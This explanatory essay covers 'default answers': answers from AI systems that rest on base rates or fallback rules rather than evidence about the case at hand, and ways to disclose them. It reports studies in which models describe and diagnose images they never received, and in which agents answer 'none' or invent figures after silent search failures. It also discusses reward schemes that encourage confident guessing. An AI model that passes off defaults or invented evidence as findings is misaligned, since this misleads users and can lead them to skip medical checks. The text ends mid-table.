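# How AI systems should disclose answers that rest on defaults rather than evidence

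## Defaults, base rates and evidence about the case

People often ask an AI system about a particular case, such as a mole, a lease or a student's record. The system may have information about that case, such as a photo, a document or search results. If it has none, it may still answer from what is usually true of such cases or from a rule for cases where information is missing. An answer like this, which would have been the same whatever the details of the case, is called a default answer. Default answers are often sensible and correct, but they can read exactly like answers based on examining the case. A user who mistakes a default answer for one of these may skip an examination they still need. A disclosure of basis tells the user that all or part of an answer rests on a default, and identifies that default.

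### The mole and the missing photo

A user attaches a photo of a mole and asks whether it is malignant. The photo fails to upload, so the system receives only the text. It replies that the mole is "almost certainly benign".

Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that 4% of such moles are malignant and that, when the system does receive a photo, it flags 90% of malignant moles and 7.5% of benign ones. The 4% is a base rate, which is how often something is true in the group the case belongs to. Here it serves as the prior, the probability one starts from before seeing any evidence about the case. A prior can also be a guess, or a leaning that training left in a model. The photo would have been case-specific evidence, meaning information about the particular case.

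Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the evidence about the case, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. The LessWrong explainer *Bayes' rule* states that the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equal the posterior odds. The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence turns up when the hypothesis is true, divided by how often it turns up when the hypothesis is false. A 4% chance of malignancy is odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. A flag is twelve times as common among malignant moles as among benign ones, so it moves the odds to 12 to 24, or 1 to 2.

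| What the system receives | Likelihood ratio | Odds of malignancy | Probability of malignancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo, flagged | 0.90 / 0.075 = 12 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Photo, not flagged | 0.10 / 0.925 ≈ 0.108 | about 1 to 222 | about 0.45% |
| No photo | 1 | 1 to 24 | 4% |

The last row follows because uploads fail as often for malignant moles as for benign ones. *Who Knows What* (2026), which concerns systems that use several kinds of input to infer what people believe, likewise gives unavailable evidence a neutral factor of 1. The factor drops below 1 only when the absence is informative, as when a claim implies that an observer would have seen something they did not see.

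Suppose a thousand users try to upload photos of their moles, every upload fails, and all of them are told "almost certainly benign". This is true for 960 of them, but the other 40 have malignant moles. For 108 of the users (36 with malignant moles and 72 with benign ones), the photo would have triggered a flag, raising their estimated risk from one in twenty-five to one in three. They cannot tell from the reply that their photos were never checked.

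The system could instead have abstained, either by declining to answer or by saying that it could not answer without the photo. Abstaining is not obviously better, since the 4% figure is useful to know.

### Rules that fill gaps

Many defaults involve no probability. A default rule supplies a conclusion when the system has no information to the contrary, and AI researchers were writing such rules by hand in the 1970s. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) surveyed them. One example comes from an airline travel system that assumed a traveller's hometown was Palo Alto if it could not determine where they lived.

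Reiter's condition was that a system may use a default hometown only if it cannot work out the hometown from what it knows. Failing to find the hometown written down is not enough. If the system has a rule that people live where their employer is, and it has the employer's address, it must use that. The condition still matters in the mole example. A user who types that the mole has doubled in size since spring has supplied case-specific evidence, even though the photo never arrived, so the system should not still answer from the 4% default.

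Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, formalized the pattern as default logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Monotonic Logic* (2001) describes each rule as having a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion. If the prerequisite holds and nothing indicates that the justification is false, one may draw the conclusion. For example, if Tweety is a bird and nothing indicates that Tweety cannot fly, one may conclude that Tweety flies. On learning that Tweety is a penguin, one withdraws that conclusion. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because a valid argument remains valid when premises are added. Reiter described default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may well overturn.

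The default rule with the most practical importance here is the closed-world assumption. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) defines it as the rule that a system takes a statement to be false if it finds no proof of it. Under the open-world assumption, the system answers only what it can prove and leaves the rest unknown. Someone who looks through an airline's schedule for a direct flight from Vancouver to New York and finds none concludes that there is none. Schedules list only the flights that exist because the pairs of cities without a direct flight are far too numerous to list. But the closed-world assumption requires perfect knowledge of the domain. If the people who compiled the schedule did not know whether a certain flight existed, a reader would still conclude that it did not.

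According to *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026), "not found" supports "no" only if the source is complete for its own scope and that scope contains everything the question asks about. For example, a question might ask whether any paper at a conference, in any track, has a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase is missing from a complete index of the whole conference, "no" is justified. Its absence from the top twenty search results, or from a complete index of the main track alone, does not justify "no", even if the titles displayed are identical in all three cases.

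Min and colleagues built 2,500 pairs of this kind, in which the question and the visible facts stay fixed and only the coverage of the source changes. With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-9B answered "no" in 37% of the cases where the right answer was "unknown", Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41%, and Gemma-4-12B in 76%. When one source in a pair was complete and the other partial, the models answered "no" to both in 57%, 68% and 98% of pairs respectively, so their answers mostly did not depend on whether the source could support them. Spelling out the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the wrong "no" answers to 28%, 12% and 25%, but made hardly any difference where the type of source was the only sign that the list was partial. These are small or inexpensive models, and the rates may not carry over to larger ones.

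Defaults also differ in what justifies them. Teaching slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005) list several rationales. Some defaults are statistical (people living in Quebec speak French). Some rest on familiarity (if you had an older brother, you would know). Some rest on inertia (a parked car stays where it was left, "for a while!"). Others are conversational (something holds "unless I tell you otherwise"). A user would have different reasons to trust or check each kind.

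### A test for default answers

Legal philosophy has a simpler version of the mole problem. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) starts with two lawsuits over harm done by a bus. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no eyewitness, but the company owns about 70% of the buses in the area. The probabilities are the same, but courts accept the eyewitness and typically refuse to find against the company on its market share alone.

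Enoch and colleagues point out that saying only the testimony is about this bus restates the puzzle without solving it. The market share bears on this bus too, and the testimony is also statistical, since about thirty of every hundred buses the witness calls blue are not. They explain the difference with a counterfactual condition they call Sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if, had it been false, the believer would most probably not have held it. If the bus had belonged to someone else, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but the market share would still have been 70%.

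A default answer is one that a prior, base rate, typical value or default rule determines, and that would have been the same if the details of the case had been different. The test is to imagine a different case while keeping everything else the same, including any fault that kept information about the case from reaching the system. Suppose a user asks about a mole, but the photo fails to upload and the system replies "almost certainly benign". If the mole had been malignant, the upload would still have failed and the system would have received the same text and given the same reply, so the reply is a default answer.

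Both halves of the definition are needed. "See a doctor if it changes" is the same advice for every mole, but it is not a default answer, because no prior or rule is standing in for missing facts. Conversely, a photo in the conversation is little proof that the answer rests on evidence about the case. Enoch and colleagues grant that bad individual evidence can also fail Sensitivity, because an unreliable witness might have said the same thing whatever happened. A system that received the photo, ignored it and answered from the base rate has still given a default answer.

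Philosophers dispute whether Sensitivity is the right condition. Michael Pardo argued that the law should use Safety, which requires, roughly, that the belief could not easily have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre defended their account against this argument in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019). The definition above doesn't require settling the dispute, because it covers only what an answer depended on, not whether the answer amounts to knowledge or should decide a lawsuit.

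### Hard cases

If a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with no document in front of it, the answer still passes the test. Had France had a different capital, the texts in the training data would have named that city, and so would the model. The answer depends on the fact through parametric knowledge, which is what a model learned in training and holds in its weights, as opposed to what it receives in the conversation. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) makes a matching point about evidence in general: whether the information at hand is sufficient depends on what the model already knows, so the same documents can suffice for one model and not for another. Parametric knowledge does not reflect changes that happen after training. If a model names the mayor of a town from memory and the town has held an election since training, the model would have given the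 same answer whoever won, so for the period since the election its answer is a default like the one about the parked car.

When evidence agrees with the base rate, defaults are hard to spot from the reply alone. Suppose the photo arrives, the reading raises no flag, and the system says "almost certainly benign", just as it did before. This is not a default answer, because a malignant mole would have triggered a flag nine times in ten and changed the answer. The user's risk is now about a ninth of what it was without the photo.

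The source of an answer is even harder to identify when a document repeats what the model would have said anyway. Suppose a user uploads a lease and asks about the notice period. The lease sets two months, which is also the most common term, and the system says "two months". Removing the lease may not show whether the system used it, because the answer could well be "two months" without it too. Swapping in a lease that sets three months is more informative. If the answer changes to three, the system was using the lease. If it stays at two, the original answer was a default that happened to be right. Researchers use the term "ablation test" for removing or swapping evidence to see whether the answer changes. If the document is public, such as a company's annual report, the model may also have learned its contents in training. An answer that ignores the upload can then still rest on knowledge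 of that specific case. Such an answer is not a default, but "according to your document" would misstate its source.

Sometimes the user asks for the default. "Put zero wherever a field is blank" is an instruction of Brachman and Levesque's conversational kind, and the resulting zeros are default answers by the test. They don't mislead anyone as long as the person reading the table gave the instruction. The definition of a default answer should not depend on whether the user needs to be told about it.

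In the example, 4% of "such moles" are malignant, but the phrase doesn't specify a group. The mole belongs to the class of all moles, the class of moles on people over sixty, and the class of moles that worried somebody enough to photograph them, and the rate may differ in each. This is the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects every major interpretation of probability, not only the one that identifies probabilities with frequencies. When a default answer rests on a base rate, somebody, or some training process, has chosen the class. A disclosure that quotes 4% without naming that class leaves out something the user could dispute.

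Being a default is also a matter of degree. If the system knows the user is seventy and uses the rate for that age, the answer depends on one detail of the case and ignores the rest. Even a photo reading can be described as placing the mole in a class, such as flagged moles, of which a third are malignant. No sharp mathematical line separates a narrow base rate from evidence, but one can still say which details would have changed the answer. The answer for the seventy-year-old would have changed with the user's age but not with the look of the mole, which is what the user was asking about. In a long answer that combines defaults with evidence, this test applies to each part separately. A travel plan, for example, can take its dates from the user's calendar and its departure city from a default.

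### What default answers are not

A hallucination, in the usual sense, is content that a model made up. A default answer can be true and well founded, with nothing made up, but a system can also fabricate evidence to go with it. The system would have done this if it had added that the mole has an even colour and a regular border. Experiments test for such fabrication by withholding an image from a model.

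A default answer can also be a confident one. Without a photo, the system can be 96% confident that the mole is benign. With a flagged photo, it should be only 67% confident, so the answer based on evidence is the less certain one. The default answer can also be well calibrated. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, so a system that says "96% likely benign" to all thousand users is perfectly calibrated without having looked at one mole. Enoch and colleagues give the more extreme example of a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Its holder can be all but certain that it lost and still, on most people's intuition, not know it until the results are in the newspaper, even if the chance of a misprint leaves the overall odds unchanged. The amount of evidence behind a probability, which theorists call its weight, is a different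 quantity from the probability itself.

Measures of success also fail to distinguish defaults from evidence. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* scores a body of information by how often a model answers correctly when asked repeatedly with that information. A system that always says "benign" scores 100% on every benign mole, even without a photo.

A missing citation is also a poor guide to whether an answer is a default. "Paris" is a remembered fact even without a footnote, and "almost certainly benign" would still be a default answer even if it cited a dermatology journal for its 4%. "Fallback" can also mean passing a request from one model to another when the first is unavailable or barred from answering, which is a separate matter.

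## Why trained models fall back on defaults

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. When the input carries little information about the right answer, the network can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common. Ordinary training can therefore produce a default even though nobody wrote a rule for one.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) proposed that when networks receive inputs unlike their training data, they tend to fall back on one particular output, the best one available to a network that ignores its input. Machine-learning researchers had mostly expected networks to behave erratically on such inputs, and often to be wrong with high confidence.

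### The best answer that ignores the input

Kang and colleagues call this output the optimal constant solution. It is the single output that gives the lowest average loss over the training data if the network must give the same output every time. With N training examples, labels y₁ to y_N and a loss function L, it is the value of f that minimizes

(1/N) × [L(f, y₁) + L(f, y₂) + … + L(f, y_N)]

The inputs do not appear in this expression, so the solution depends only on the labels and the loss.

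Developers train most classifiers with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. Suppose 4% of the mole photos in a training set show malignant moles, and a network gives every photo the same probability p of malignancy. Its average loss is −0.04 ln p − 0.96 ln(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.04/p = 0.96/(1 − p), which holds only at p = 0.04. The average loss there is 0.168, compared with 0.194 at p = 0.01, 0.193 at p = 0.10 and 0.693 at p = 0.50. The same calculation works for any number of labels, so the optimal constant solution under cross-entropy is the frequency of each label in the training data.

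The label frequencies in the training data need not match the base rate among users. For example, a developer may collect equal numbers of malignant and benign photos so that the network trains on enough of the rarer malignant ones. The best constant prediction is then a 50% chance of malignancy. Other losses give other constants, such as the average label for squared error.

The formula also applies when there is no photo. If training includes questions about moles without photos, and nothing in the text distinguishes the malignant cases from the benign ones, the network has to give them all the same output. The output with the lowest loss is then the share of malignant moles in that group. This default is the best use of the information the network has. But if a system reports only the more likely label when it turns the output into words, it answers "benign" every time and leaves out the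 4% chance that the mole is malignant.

### What happens on unfamiliar inputs

A photo can also be unlike anything in the training data. Kang and colleagues tested this case on eight datasets of images and text. For example, they trained models on photographs and tested them on sketches, or trained them on some people's product reviews and tested them on other people's. One dataset is close to the mole example, in which the training images show skin lesions from patients in one set of countries and the test images show lesions from patients in another.

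The researchers measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a small second model to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant that this model could not tell them apart, and 1 meant that it always could. They then measured how far the main network's outputs were from the optimal constant solution. This distance generally shrank as the score rose, for three different losses and for both convolutional networks and a transformer. Some of the networks also predicted how widely the answer might vary, and that prediction grew on unfamiliar inputs, as the hypothesis requires, so the outputs were not simply getting smaller.

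Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights and adds constants called biases. According to Kang and colleagues, after training, the internal representations of familiar inputs line up well with the weights. Those of unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so the products are smaller. This shrinkage builds up over the later layers until the biases largely determine the output. When they computed what small image networks would output if the signal reaching a late layer were zero, the result closely matched the optimal constant solution. They found the same shrinkage in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their mathematical analysis covers only a simplified kind of network. Even there, the bias matches the overall label frequencies only if the examples the network gets right by the narrowest margin have the same mix of labels as the rest.

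The pattern does not always hold. When Kang and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to fool a classifier, its outputs moved away from the constant. A network that estimated age from faces moved toward the constant when the photos were blurred, but speckled noise moved it away, with noisier photos producing older estimates. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, so it took the noise as strong evidence of age. An unfamiliar input can thus produce either a default or a confident misreading, and they could not say in general which to expect.

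Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, add that reversion depends on the type of network. It is likely where something bounds the output, as in a classifier whose probabilities must sum to one, or where layers rescale their signals and the input has many dimensions. If a network predicts an unbounded number from a few inputs, without rescaling, its output tends to keep rising or falling instead. A network that learns x² between −3 and 3, for example, may continue beyond 3 in a nearly straight line, giving about 27 at x = 6, where the right answer is 36. Rocha and colleagues consider reversion more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling answer arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

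### How finetuning sets a language model's default

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining on a large body of text, then go through a further stage, finetuning on selected questions and answers, which shapes how they respond. Some finetuning questions concern things the model did not learn in pretraining. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that these unfamiliar examples set the default. The right answer to each is hard for the model to learn, but the model can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions get. Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess". It is defined in the same way as the optimal constant solution, except that the sum runs over only the unfamiliar finetuning examples instead of all the training data.

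The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, using four-option multiple-choice questions. They treated a question as less familiar when the pretrained model gave the correct answer a lower probability. They then finetuned two versions of the model. In the first version's training data, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second version's data, the familiar questions kept that even spread, but the correct answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half.

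On familiar test questions, both versions favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first version's predictions approached 25% for each letter, while the second's approached 50% B and 50% C. The second version's default did not simply follow the label frequencies of the whole finetuning set, which would have given A and D some probability too.

The same thing happened with short trivia questions. A version finetuned only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When Kang and colleagues relabelled the unfamiliar examples "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply instead. A third version had just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were unrelated to familiarity, and so was the model's use of the phrase. The model's behaviour therefore depended more on which questions had those labels than on how many there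 were.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers, produced either default depending on the rewards:

| Reward scheme | Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Average for a random guess among four | Default on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining costs as much as an error | +2 | −3 | −3 | −1.75 | Guess |
| Abstaining costs nothing | +2 | −3 | 0 | −1.75 | Abstain |

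A random guess scores higher than abstaining under the first scheme and lower under the second. Grading that gives no credit for admitting ignorance similarly encourages guessing.

The second scheme would not lead a model to abstain in the mole example, though. Answering "benign" to everyone is right 96% of the time and scores 0.96 × 2 − 0.04 × 3 = 1.80 on average, while abstaining scores 0. Abstaining would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded 48. Such rewards discourage blind guesses that are usually wrong, but they encourage a default answer that is usually right, whether or not the model tells the user that nobody looked at the mole.

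Defaults can also enter through the reward model, a second model trained to score answers when checking each one would be too expensive. If the unfamiliar examples in its training data mostly had high scores, it gives high scores to claims it cannot assess, and so rewards invention. Kang and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with a cautious one, whose unfamiliar examples mostly had low scores. In plot summaries of books and films, 54% of statements were true when the model was trained with the ordinary reward model, and 80% when it was trained with the cautious one. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, a little-known series, a model without either kind of reward training made up a yellow dog and its owner. The model trained with the cautious reward model invented far less. It described the series only as short films with puppets, which was partly wrong because it was a television show.

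These experiments used one small model finetuned for narrow tasks, and the authors note that their explanation fits entirely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones, which are common. Evidence can also be missing when the subject is familiar. A model may know a great deal about moles but have no information about the user's mole.

### A classifier with nothing to read

*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (Khan and T, 2026) describes a case closer to the missing photo. It studies Laya, a small public model that reads a question, a list of options and a text, then assigns each option a probability without generating prose. By default, Laya reads at most 512 tokens (word fragments) in total and silently drops the rest. If the decisive passage comes after the cutoff, Laya answers without it.

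Khan and T gave the model documents made only of neutral office text, such as notices about room bookings and badge rules, to see what it would answer. They compared its answers with the labels of the passages they had left out.

| Question | Share of the commonest correct label | Share of Laya's most frequent answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (3 options) | 41.7% | 90.7% | 25% |
| Hardware failure (5) | 25.0% | 98.1% | 25% |
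| Urgency (3) | 47.2% | 71.3% | 39% |
| Topic (12) | 16.7% | 74.1% | 3% |
| Department or customer loss (2 or 3) | 48.5% | 91.9% | 42% |

A nearly constant output would concentrate a model's answers heavily on one option, because the same option would rank first each time. But the option Laya chose most often was often not the most common correct label. Always choosing the most common topic would have been right about 17% of the time, whereas Laya was right 3% of the time.

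This does not refute the 2023 hypothesis, which concerns label frequencies in the training data, not the test set. Still, label frequencies seem to be an incomplete explanation. Khan and T also finetuned two versions of Laya, one on short texts and the other on the same texts plus longer copies of some of them. The original and the two finetuned versions all had different defaults, even though the finetuned versions were trained on largely the same labelled examples. The office text may also have served as a kind of evidence. Khan and T suggest that Laya classifies the whole document, so a page of routine notices seems unremarkable, but they did not test this.

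Finetuning strengthened the model's defaults. On the sentiment question, the version finetuned on short texts gave its favourite answer for every document without evidence. Across the questions, mean confidence on such documents rose from 0.57 before finetuning to 0.67 after finetuning on short texts and 0.83 after adding the long ones. A likely reason is that every finetuning example contained the passage that determined its label, so the model was trained to answer confidently but not to recognize when evidence was missing. Some newer training methods reward calibration directly. The study covers one model, with one training run per finetuned version, and its documents and labels are machine-made, so the exact figures should not be assumed to hold for other systems.

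### When "can't answer" is the default

Chat models often decline to answer, which suggests that developers can make abstention the default. In 2025, interpretability researchers at Anthropic looked for the mechanism behind this behavior in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They traced how features, meaning patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, strengthen or suppress one another as the model produces an answer.

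When a model was given an unfinished sentence about which sport "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, plays, without chat formatting, it filled in "pickleball". When asked the same thing as a chat question, it apologized and said it had no definite record of him. Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features behind the apology. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt switched this group on, so it appeared to be active by default. When the question named Michael Jordan instead, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the group, and the model answered "basketball".

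The researchers tested this by changing the strength of features inside the model. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, and weakening them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it sound unsure. However, strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and many effects required unusually large changes, so the researchers regarded the circuit as only part of the mechanism. Their finding builds on *Do I Know This Entity?*, which identified internal directions in language models that indicate whether the model recognizes a person or a film, and showed that these directions affect its behaviour.

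This circuit fits the reversion results if we consider the two stages of training separately. Pretraining teaches the model that a sentence about which sport someone plays ends with a sport, so it guesses a plausible sport when it doesn't recognize the name. Finetuning then makes "I can't answer" the default response to unfamiliar names, much as relabelling changed the default in the trivia experiment, and signs that a name is familiar suppress that response. Nobody has shown that the "can't answer" features in Claude arose this way, but the 2024 experiments give reason to expect it.

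Familiarity is an imperfect signal, however. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, apparently because the model recognized his name, and weakening them enough made it decline. The mole question could go wrong in a similar way. Moles and melanoma are familiar topics, so a mechanism that responds to familiarity might lead the model to answer even though the photo is missing. The Anthropic experiments do not show whether this happens, because they concerned facts a model might remember, not evidence missing from the conversation.

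In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three kinds of unanswerable questions: those with no definite answer, those about passages that did not contain the answer, and those from which a supporting document had been removed. Just before each model began its reply, they compared how strongly it favored its top word for starting an answer with how strongly it favored its top word for starting an abstention. On average, the models favored answering on 27% of these questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

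Even on questions where these models ended up abstaining, their internal state favoured an answer through roughly the first 80% of their layers. Components that promote abstention acted mostly after that and were often too weak to reverse the result. Answering therefore looks like the default in these models and abstaining like a late correction, the opposite of what was found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether "can't answer" features are on by default, and the two teams used different models, questions and methods, so each account may be right for the models it describes.

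The models' internal activity also contained more information about whether a question was answerable than their behaviour showed. A small classifier that used the activity of the relevant components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own leanings. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the procedure on two larger models, of 27 and 35 billion parameters, and the classifier again did better, by about six percentage points on datasets it had not been trained on.

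Safety training may also contribute to a model's tendency to decline. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and finetuned versions of each. Refusing a harmful request and declining for lack of knowledge shifted the models' internal states in largely the same direction. A detector trained only on safety refusals distinguished knowledge refusals from ordinary answers with 80% to 86% accuracy. A detector trained on knowledge refusals was less accurate on safety refusals, at 58% to 63%.

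## Cases in which a default passed for evidence

The training experiments explain where default answers come from, but not how often a user would get one without warning. To measure that, researchers remove something an answer needs, such as an image or a working search, and read the model's reply.

### Missing images

The study closest to the mole example is *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them to models without any images. They call a reply a mirage if it describes the absent image without expressing doubt or saying that it is making an assumption. GPT-5, one of the models tested, judged the replies.

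On average, the models (GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants) produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro read out a Texas number plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each with supporting detail.

For most models, the rate of inventing evidence rose to between 90% and 100% when the researchers added an instruction, common in model evaluations, to base statements on the visual evidence.

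These figures are for models accessed through APIs, the connections that other software uses. In the companies' own chat apps, models acknowledged the missing image more often, and Asadi and colleagues suspect that the apps have extra safeguards. But when the words "Number of attachments: 1" were added to the question, mirages in the apps rose to rates similar to those through the APIs. An app that records an attachment and then loses the file could send a model much the same message.

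When Gemini-3-Pro diagnosed images it had not been given, diseases together outnumbered answers of "normal" and answers with no diagnosis. The researchers told the model that it had one attachment, attached nothing, and asked it to describe a skin mole and give a final diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times, then did the same for a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and no diagnosis were still among the most frequent individual outcomes. Melanoma, carcinoma and a severe type of heart attack were among the most common diseases.

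A default that followed the 4% base rate in the running example would nearly always be "benign". Nobody has tested why Gemini-3-Pro leaned towards disease instead. One plausible reason is its training data, since medical images with a written diagnosis often appear in textbooks, case reports and teaching collections, which over-represent disease. The prompt may also have contributed, because asking for a "final diagnosis" suggests that there is something to diagnose. GPT-5, however, described one missing chest X-ray as normal. A failed upload could therefore cause false alarm or false reassurance, and a user cannot assume that an unmarked default reflects the base rate.

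Mirages also undermine the benchmarks that developers use to show that their models can interpret images. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images or video frames. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Lucky guesses account for some of this. One benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so random guessing would get about half of them right, which is over 60% of the score of a model that is 80% accurate with the scans.

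On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 44% of the questions correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Random guessing would give 20%, so luck does not explain all of its correct answers without images. Gemini-3-Pro depended on the images more, scoring 32% without them and 69% with them.

The researchers also finetuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays. On unseen test questions, it beat every image-reading model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned which answers tend to go with which wording in that benchmark, so its answers would have been the same whatever the X-rays showed.

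Results for GPT-5.1 suggest that an unmarked default can differ from the best guess a model gives when told that evidence is missing. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks the researchers tried when they told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse with this notice in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2.

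Asadi and colleagues infer that a model behaving as though it has an image uses cues in the question that it does not use when it guesses deliberately. They did not examine the model's internals to check this. They also tested only one wording of the notice, which may have lowered the scores. If they are right, telling a model about a gap can change its answer as well as how it labels the answer.

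B-Clean, a proposed remedy for benchmarks, runs every model in a comparison without images and drops each question that any of them got right. It then scores the models, with images, on the remaining questions. With three models, this left only 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks, and the ranking of the models changed on two of the benchmarks.

GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below random guessing, after the benchmark was filtered with B-Clean. B-Clean keeps only the questions that the models got wrong without images, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. The low score therefore does not show that GPT-5.1 could not use the images. B-Clean also removes questions that a model could have answered from the image but happened to guess correctly without it. For these reasons, the researchers use the cleaned scores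 to compare those particular models, not to measure how well each one interprets images.

### Searches that fail without an error

A failed search can look like a valid result because many databases respond the same way to a search that matched nothing and a search they could not interpret. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a people-search service that finds 28,417 people at the job level "vp" and none at "vice_president", and reports success both times.

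The researchers tested agents (models that can call tools) from eight model families. One task was to count the people in engineering roles at US companies. The service's documentation gave "executive" as an example of a department but did not list the other accepted terms, and "engineering" was not an accepted term. In 94 runs, the agent ended with zero rows. A separate model then sorted what the agent told the user into overlapping categories.

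| Outcome | Share of the 94 runs |
|---|---|
| Agent tried a different search term before answering | 12% |
| Agent recovered a real result | 0% |
| Agent told the user that there were none | 41% |
| Agent told the user this without any hedge | 28% |
| Agent invented a figure | 12% |

Most replies hedged, for example by saying that the database might not cover every company, so Li and colleagues reject the simple claim that agents blindly report false negatives. They add that a hedge passes the problem to a user who knows less about the search than the agent does. When the search succeeded, the agents did not claim that there were no results, so the false negatives came from the failed search rather than a general habit of overclaiming.

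Agents that tried again were unlikely to succeed. They searched for information security staff using synonyms such as "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service's accepted term was "it". One agent removed the filter and received 42.6 million records.

The wrong answers had two sources. The reply "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies" applied the closed-world assumption to a failed search. Another reply drew on parametric knowledge to put the number at 5 to 7 million. That figure is much closer to the truth than zero, and it is not strictly a default answer if it rests on remembered statistics. But a user who asked for a search would take it for the search's result.

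The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In nine of its ten runs, one model asserted that there were none, and it never hedged. Another produced eight of the roughly eleven invented figures.

Sometimes a search returns results, but not for what the user requested. Another service's documentation described the condition of a car as "used or new", although the service also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the agents searched for used ones in all 23 attempts. They got plausible listings, so there was no empty result to arouse suspicion.

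For the people-search service, failures fell from 88 out of 88 attempts to 0 out of 89 when the researchers put the full list of accepted departments into the tool's machine-readable description.

Li and colleagues chose search fields that they knew would trap the agents, so their percentages describe what happens after such a failure, not how often it occurs. On two other services, 355 tool calls produced no misleading empty results. Li and colleagues are also affiliated with Monid, whose service carried all the searches. They argue that the findings are unflattering to the vendors behind Monid and not favourable to Monid itself. However, in a related experiment Monid's own checks produced 110 of the 111 proper error messages, which reflects well on the company.

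Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) found many similar gaps in scientific databases. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, they examined 15 biological and medical databases that an agent reached through ToolUniverse, a collection of tools for AI systems. In 198 test cases, they confirmed 91 failures in which a tool appeared to work but gave incomplete or misleading information without warning the user. The database's API caused 52 of these failures, and the wrapper, the code that connects the API to the agent, caused 25.

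Searches of an archive with more than 61,000 entries returned at most 1,000. Another database supplied gene activity values without units, so the agent had to infer them. A third returned a score on a logarithmic scale, and the agent read a score of 500 as a plain count. In each case, an agent can rely on a default assumption, such as that the list is complete, the units are the usual ones, or the number is a count.

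The agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused authorization, but often did not mention that results might be cut off. Singh and colleagues observed this but did not give a rate. The figure of 91 out of 198 is also not an estimate of how often such tools fail, because they built the test cases around problems they already suspected.

### Documents and lists with gaps

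Documents often answer only part of a question. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote three-part questions and supplied reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. In one example, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough. The material might cover only the first two.

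This pilot study used 30 combinations of question and material and ran each five times on two inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. It scored each part of an answer separately. In a second condition, a short added instruction told the model to answer only from the material and to say so when it did not cover a part. Two other models, or in one case the same model, acted as judges:

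| Measure | Model | Instruction | Judged by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Judged by Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
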